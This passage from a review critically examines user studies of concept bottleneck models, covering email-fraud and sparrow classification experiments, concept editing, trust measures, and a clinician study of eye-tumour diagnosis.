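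### Two tasks and four groups

The participants were native English speakers in the UK, recruited through Prolific. Each person judged ten items and rated their confidence in every answer. They got no feedback during the task, but the researchers promised £5 to the five most accurate people in each group. There were four groups:

- No support: people saw only the email or photograph.
- Label only: they also saw the model's answer.
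- Fixed concepts: they saw the answer and six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others.
- Editable concepts: they could also click a box to switch its concept on or off, and the model updated its answer.

In the email task, the concepts "problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" indicated fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" indicated a legitimate message. In the bird task, a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides indicated Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest indicated the Savannah sparrow.

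The models classified 92.3% of test emails and 81.4% of test sparrows correctly. However, the researchers chose the items so that each participant saw eight the model got right and two it got wrong. Anyone who always copied the model's answer would therefore score 80%.

Some of the study's other design choices favoured the concepts. The researchers removed senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the boxes. To avoid CUB's labelling faults, they used only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were visible. People sorting their own email would have more clues than the participants did, and people watching birds outdoors would have worse views.

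### Accuracy in the four groups

The table gives each group's accuracy. The p-values compare it with the group without support and include a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% (p = .043) | 79% (p = .512) |
| Fixed concepts | 83% (p < .001) | 82% (p = .016) |
| Editable concepts | 83% (p = .002) | 83% (p = .005) |

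All three kinds of support helped with emails, but with sparrows, only the two concept groups did significantly better than unaided people. But when Bogani and colleagues compared the supported groups directly, neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group in either task. The smallest p-value was .637, for editable concepts with sparrows.

The experiments don't rule out a benefit either. For sparrows, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high with editable concepts as with the label alone. The published standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.1 before any correction, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a substantial advantage.

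Unaided people scored below the model's 80% in both tasks. People with only the label did about as well as the model (81% and 79%), and the concept groups scored two or three points above it. The researchers did not test whether that lead could be due to chance.

The concept groups' instructions also listed the six features, defined each one and explained which class it supported. The other two groups in the sparrow task saw three example photographs of each species but no such list. The list gave the concept groups an advantage that didn't depend on the model's concept predictions, since someone who has just read that Savannah sparrows have striped chests can use that knowledge whatever the boxes show. Testing a fifth group with the label and the list but no boxes would have measured how much of the gain came from the list.

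### When the model was wrong

Both tasks had only two possible answers, so people were right on the model's mistakes whenever they rejected its answer. For the supported groups,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.8 \times \text{share of right answers followed} + 0.2 \times \text{share of wrong answers rejected}$$

With emails, people who saw fixed concepts rejected 68% of the wrong answers, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = .047). This is the study's best evidence that seeing concepts helps people catch mistakes. For example, someone might distrust a verdict of "fraudulent" if the model has detected time pressure in an email that sets no deadline.

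But the evidence comes from only six misclassified emails, and each person saw two of them. The p-value is also close to the significance threshold. People who could edit the concepts saw the same boxes, but they were not significantly better than the label-only group at rejecting wrong answers (p = 1).

The benefit also didn't appear with sparrows. The published averages imply that unaided people were right on roughly 70% of the photographs the model got wrong, compared with 50% to 60% for the supported groups. None of these differences was significant, although the one between unaided people and those with fixed concepts came close (p = .058). The concept groups did better overall because of the photographs the model classified correctly. On those, accuracy was 74% without support, 85% with the label, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable ones.

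Expertise may affect how people respond to wrong advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe, describes a study of diagnostic advice from language models. Non-experts tended to trust wrong advice, while clinicians more often recognised the mistakes. The sparrow task was deliberately unfamiliar, so experienced birdwatchers might have rejected more of the model's errors.

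### Which concepts people changed

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Across everyone who could edit, people were more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts changed | 9% | 5% |
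| Changes per person | 6.9 | 9.6 |

Such changes reduce the number of wrong concepts only if enough were wrong to begin with. If $e$ is the initial share of wrong concepts, the changes to emails correct a share $0.22e$ of all concepts and introduce errors in a share $0.09(1-e)$, so errors fall only if $e$ is above 29%. For sparrows, the threshold is 13%.

Each person saw 60 concept values, six for each of ten items. If nobody changed the same value twice, the figures in the table imply that about 19% of the email concepts and 39% of the sparrow concepts were wrong. The average person would then have corrected 2.5 email concepts and made 4.4 correct ones wrong, but corrected 7.8 sparrow concepts and made only 1.8 wrong. These are rough estimates, because some people may have clicked the same box repeatedly. Some of the email changes counted as errors may also have been reasonable differences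 of opinion, since language models had produced the stored labels. Still, the estimates suggest that editing improved the sparrow concepts but not the email concepts.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. People were right on 88% of the sparrow photographs for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others (p < .001). With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

Researchers who simulate clinicians assume much more thorough corrections. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), correcting every wrong concept raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for masses. The researchers call this workflow idealised because it assumes that someone already knows which concepts are wrong. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* reports higher accuracy on every set of skin-lesion images after a similar full correction.

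### The 86% result and who it leaves out

The most favourable result for concept models in this study comes from excluding the 30 people who never edited a sparrow concept. The remaining 56 had an accuracy of 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = .049).

This comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups, because the editors selected themselves, as did the blackjack players who used sliders. The label-only group presumably included uninterested people too, but nobody could identify and remove them. The 30 people dropped scored about 78%, close to the label-only average.

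Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because dropping non-editors from the email study did not produce a comparable improvement. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. The figures below are the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to the label alone.

| Task | Everyone | Without non-editors |
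|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.15 (p = 1) | 1.41 (p = .257) |
| Sparrows | 1.39 (p = .637) | 1.89 (p = .049) |

Excluding people who did not edit concepts raised the estimate in both tasks, though more for sparrows. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, the email difference would also have been significant (p ≈ .04). Since changing an email's concepts was not linked to a better answer, the people who edited them probably did better for some other reason, such as taking more care. That could also explain part of the sparrow result.

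Among the 56 people who edited concepts, editing a photograph's concepts was still linked to classifying it correctly, which makes the link harder to explain by differences between people. But these editors chose which photographs to edit, and someone who can clearly see stripes on a bird's chest is more likely both to correct the "striped chest" box and to name the right species. Researchers could test whether the editing itself helped by allowing it on a random half of the photographs.

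The rise from 83% to 86% came more from items the model got right than from items it got wrong, although Bogani and colleagues attribute it mainly to people resisting the model's errors. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on the items the model got wrong and from 89% to 91% on the items it got right. But the model got only two of the ten items wrong, so those two added about 1 point to overall accuracy, while the other eight added about 1.6. The editors' advantage over the label-only group was also significant only on photographs that the model classified correctly (p = .031), which gives little support to the idea that editing helps people catch a model's mistakes.

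The researchers excluded 38% of participants from the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% in the email study. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without support and only nine in the group with editable concepts. The researchers suggest that people without support were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden in it. Those who remained in that group may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was. The researchers assigned the last 151 people to the depleted groups instead of at random, but the results were the same when they analysed only the first 400.

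### Why the two tasks may differ

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when users find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and interact with the model. Their two tasks differed in several ways that fit this explanation.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given with the highest confidence | 25% | 12% |
| Answers rated as pure guesses | 3% | 7% |
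| Two researchers' initial agreement on the concepts | 74% | 90% |
| Concept F1 on test items | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Model's accuracy with predicted concepts | 92.3% | 81.4% |
| Model's accuracy with true concepts | 93% | 100% |

Familiarity affected people's confidence more than their performance. They felt surer about emails than sparrows, but their unaided accuracy was almost the same in both tasks (76% and 73%). People who feel sure of an answer have less reason to look at the boxes, even if they are often wrong.

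The concepts in the email task were also more subjective. Two of the researchers independently labelled the study's items using the definitions that participants had read, and they disagreed much more often about emails than about sparrows. Whether a message has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, so a participant who changes that box may disagree with the stored label without being wrong.

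The last two rows suggest another explanation, which doesn't depend on users. Even replacing every predicted concept in the test emails with its stored label would barely have improved the model, because most of its errors seem to come from the step between the concepts and the answer. For sparrows, using the stored labels would have eliminated every error, partly because all the birds of a species share the same labels. The researchers chose the misclassified items by hand, so these figures may not hold exactly for the items people saw.

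The two tasks differed in all these ways at once, so the study can't show which difference mattered. The researchers' three conditions are reasonable hypotheses that further experiments could test by varying one property at a time.

The concepts in the sparrow task were also not perfectly well defined. The encoder learned CUB's attribute "brown crown", but participants saw it labelled "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. A bird can have a brown crown without a tuft. The encoder also learned the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, but participants saw this labelled "warm-coloured eyebrow". When participants corrected these two concepts, they were therefore judging different features from the ones the encoder had learned to detect. The two concepts had the lowest F1 scores of the six, 0.38 and 0.49.

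A model can also have a good average score and still detect one concept poorly. The email model's overall concept F1 was good, but it detected only 7% of the test emails that asked the reader to open an attachment, a request that is one of the easier features for a person to notice.

### Confidence and trust

People who saw concepts were not significantly more confident than people who saw only a label. With emails, confidence was about the same in all four groups (p = .588). With sparrows, people with editable concepts had a median confidence of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 for people without support (p = .025). Both concept groups also rated fewer answers as pure guesses than unaided people did. The researchers did not report whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so the higher confidence may not have been a better guide to accuracy.

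At the end, people in the three supported groups rated eight statements about the model on a seven-point scale. Overall trust did not differ significantly between groups in either task (p = .187 and .076). After the researchers excluded people who made no edits, ratings of one statement, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user", differed in both tasks. Editors gave it a median rating of 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group.

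Bogani and colleagues suggest that working with the concepts may have undermined people's trust in the model. If so, it made this judgment less accurate, because the statement was true: the model was right on 80% of the items, and unaided novices were right on 76% and 73%. The editors may have seen several wrong boxes and underestimated how often the final answer was right. They may also have been more sceptical from the start, since this comparison has the same selection problem as the 86% result.

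The researchers also measured trust through behaviour instead of ratings. Using the sparrow photographs that the model had classified correctly, they tested whether people were more likely to reject its answer when more of its concepts were wrong. Each additional concept error multiplied the odds of accepting the right answer by 0.72 when concepts were fixed and by 1.21 when they were editable. The difference between these effects was significant (p = .042), but neither effect was significant on its own.

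Editing may therefore stop people from rejecting a good answer over a bad explanation, perhaps because they can fix a box and see that the answer stays the same. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and no photograph in it had more than two wrong concepts.

### A model with little room for leakage

The study shows almost nothing about how leakage affects users, because the design of the models prevented most leakage. The researchers trained the label predictor on true concepts, coded as −1 for absent and +1 for present, so it never learned to use extra information in the encoder's output. The encoder consisted of a pretrained network and six separate concept classifiers. For the birds, the researchers trained these classifiers only on photographs of the 198 species other than the two sparrows.

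Leakage was still possible in principle. When the models classified a new item, the label predictor received graded concept scores between −1 and +1, but users saw only blue or grey boxes. A white throat with a score of 0.1 looked the same as one with a score of 0.9. Even someone who knew all six weights therefore could not always work out the model's answer from the screen, and the instructions warned people that the same combination of boxes could lead to different answers.

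The boxes also let people contradict the model's concepts but not confirm them. Clicking a concept set it to the opposite extreme, and clicking it again restored the original score, so someone who agreed that the throat was white could not raise a weak score of 0.1 to a definite yes. The boxes did avoid the ambiguous slider positions in the study by Furby and colleagues.

To study how leakage affects users, researchers would need two models with similar accuracy and similar visible concepts, only one of which leaks. They could then compare how well people predict, correct and reject the two models' answers.

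### Doctors diagnosing eye tumours

*A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a concept bottleneck model can improve clinicians' decisions. The model uses up to three kinds of eye scan to distinguish three types of tumour in the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. A language model extracted the concepts from the medical reports of 97 patients, and two senior specialists revised them into a final list of 103, including "late-stage staining".

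Six trainee ophthalmologists and two senior specialists diagnosed the same cases with and without the model, two months apart so that they would not remember the cases. With the model, they saw its ten most active concepts and could adjust the scores.

| Doctors | Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six trainees | Accuracy | 51.9% | 65.5% |
| Six trainees | F1 | 38.5% | 54.7% |
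| Two specialists | Accuracy | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Two specialists | F1 | 84.6% | 85.7% |

The trainees improved substantially, while the specialists, who were already very accurate, hardly changed. The 42% improvement in the paper's headline claim is the relative rise in the trainees' F1 score, from 38.5% to 54.7%. Accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points.

This improvement may not have come from the concepts, because no group saw the model's diagnosis without them and the trainees may have learned something in the two months between sessions. It is also unclear whether the doctors saw the model's diagnosis or only its concepts. The model's F1 score was 91.0%, so trainees who copied its diagnosis would have scored far above 54.7%. They either didn't see the diagnosis or often rejected it when it was right.

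The test set was also unbalanced, with melanoma in 39 of its 58 patients. If the doctors diagnosed all 58, as the reported percentages suggest, always answering "melanoma" would have been right 67% of the time, slightly more often than the trainees were with the model. F1 gives more weight to the rarer tumours than accuracy does, so its rise is better evidence of improvement. Only about half of the model's top ten concepts matched the specialists' annotations (a precision of 0.54), so the trainees also had many doubtful concepts to sort through.

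Other recent work with clinicians is consistent with these findings but doesn't directly test concept bottleneck models. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2026) reports that concept-based explanations from its medical image model, ConceptCLIP, helped clinicians verify correct predictions and identify possible errors. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that explanations in dermatologists' own terms increased trust and confidence.

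*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later study, compared AI support with and without explanations, which Wu and colleagues had not done. In the experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with detailed explanations than with a standard AI system that gave none. The gap between the concept groups and the label-only groups in the email and sparrow studies was similar, at two to four points, but the difference in the dermatology study was statistically significant.
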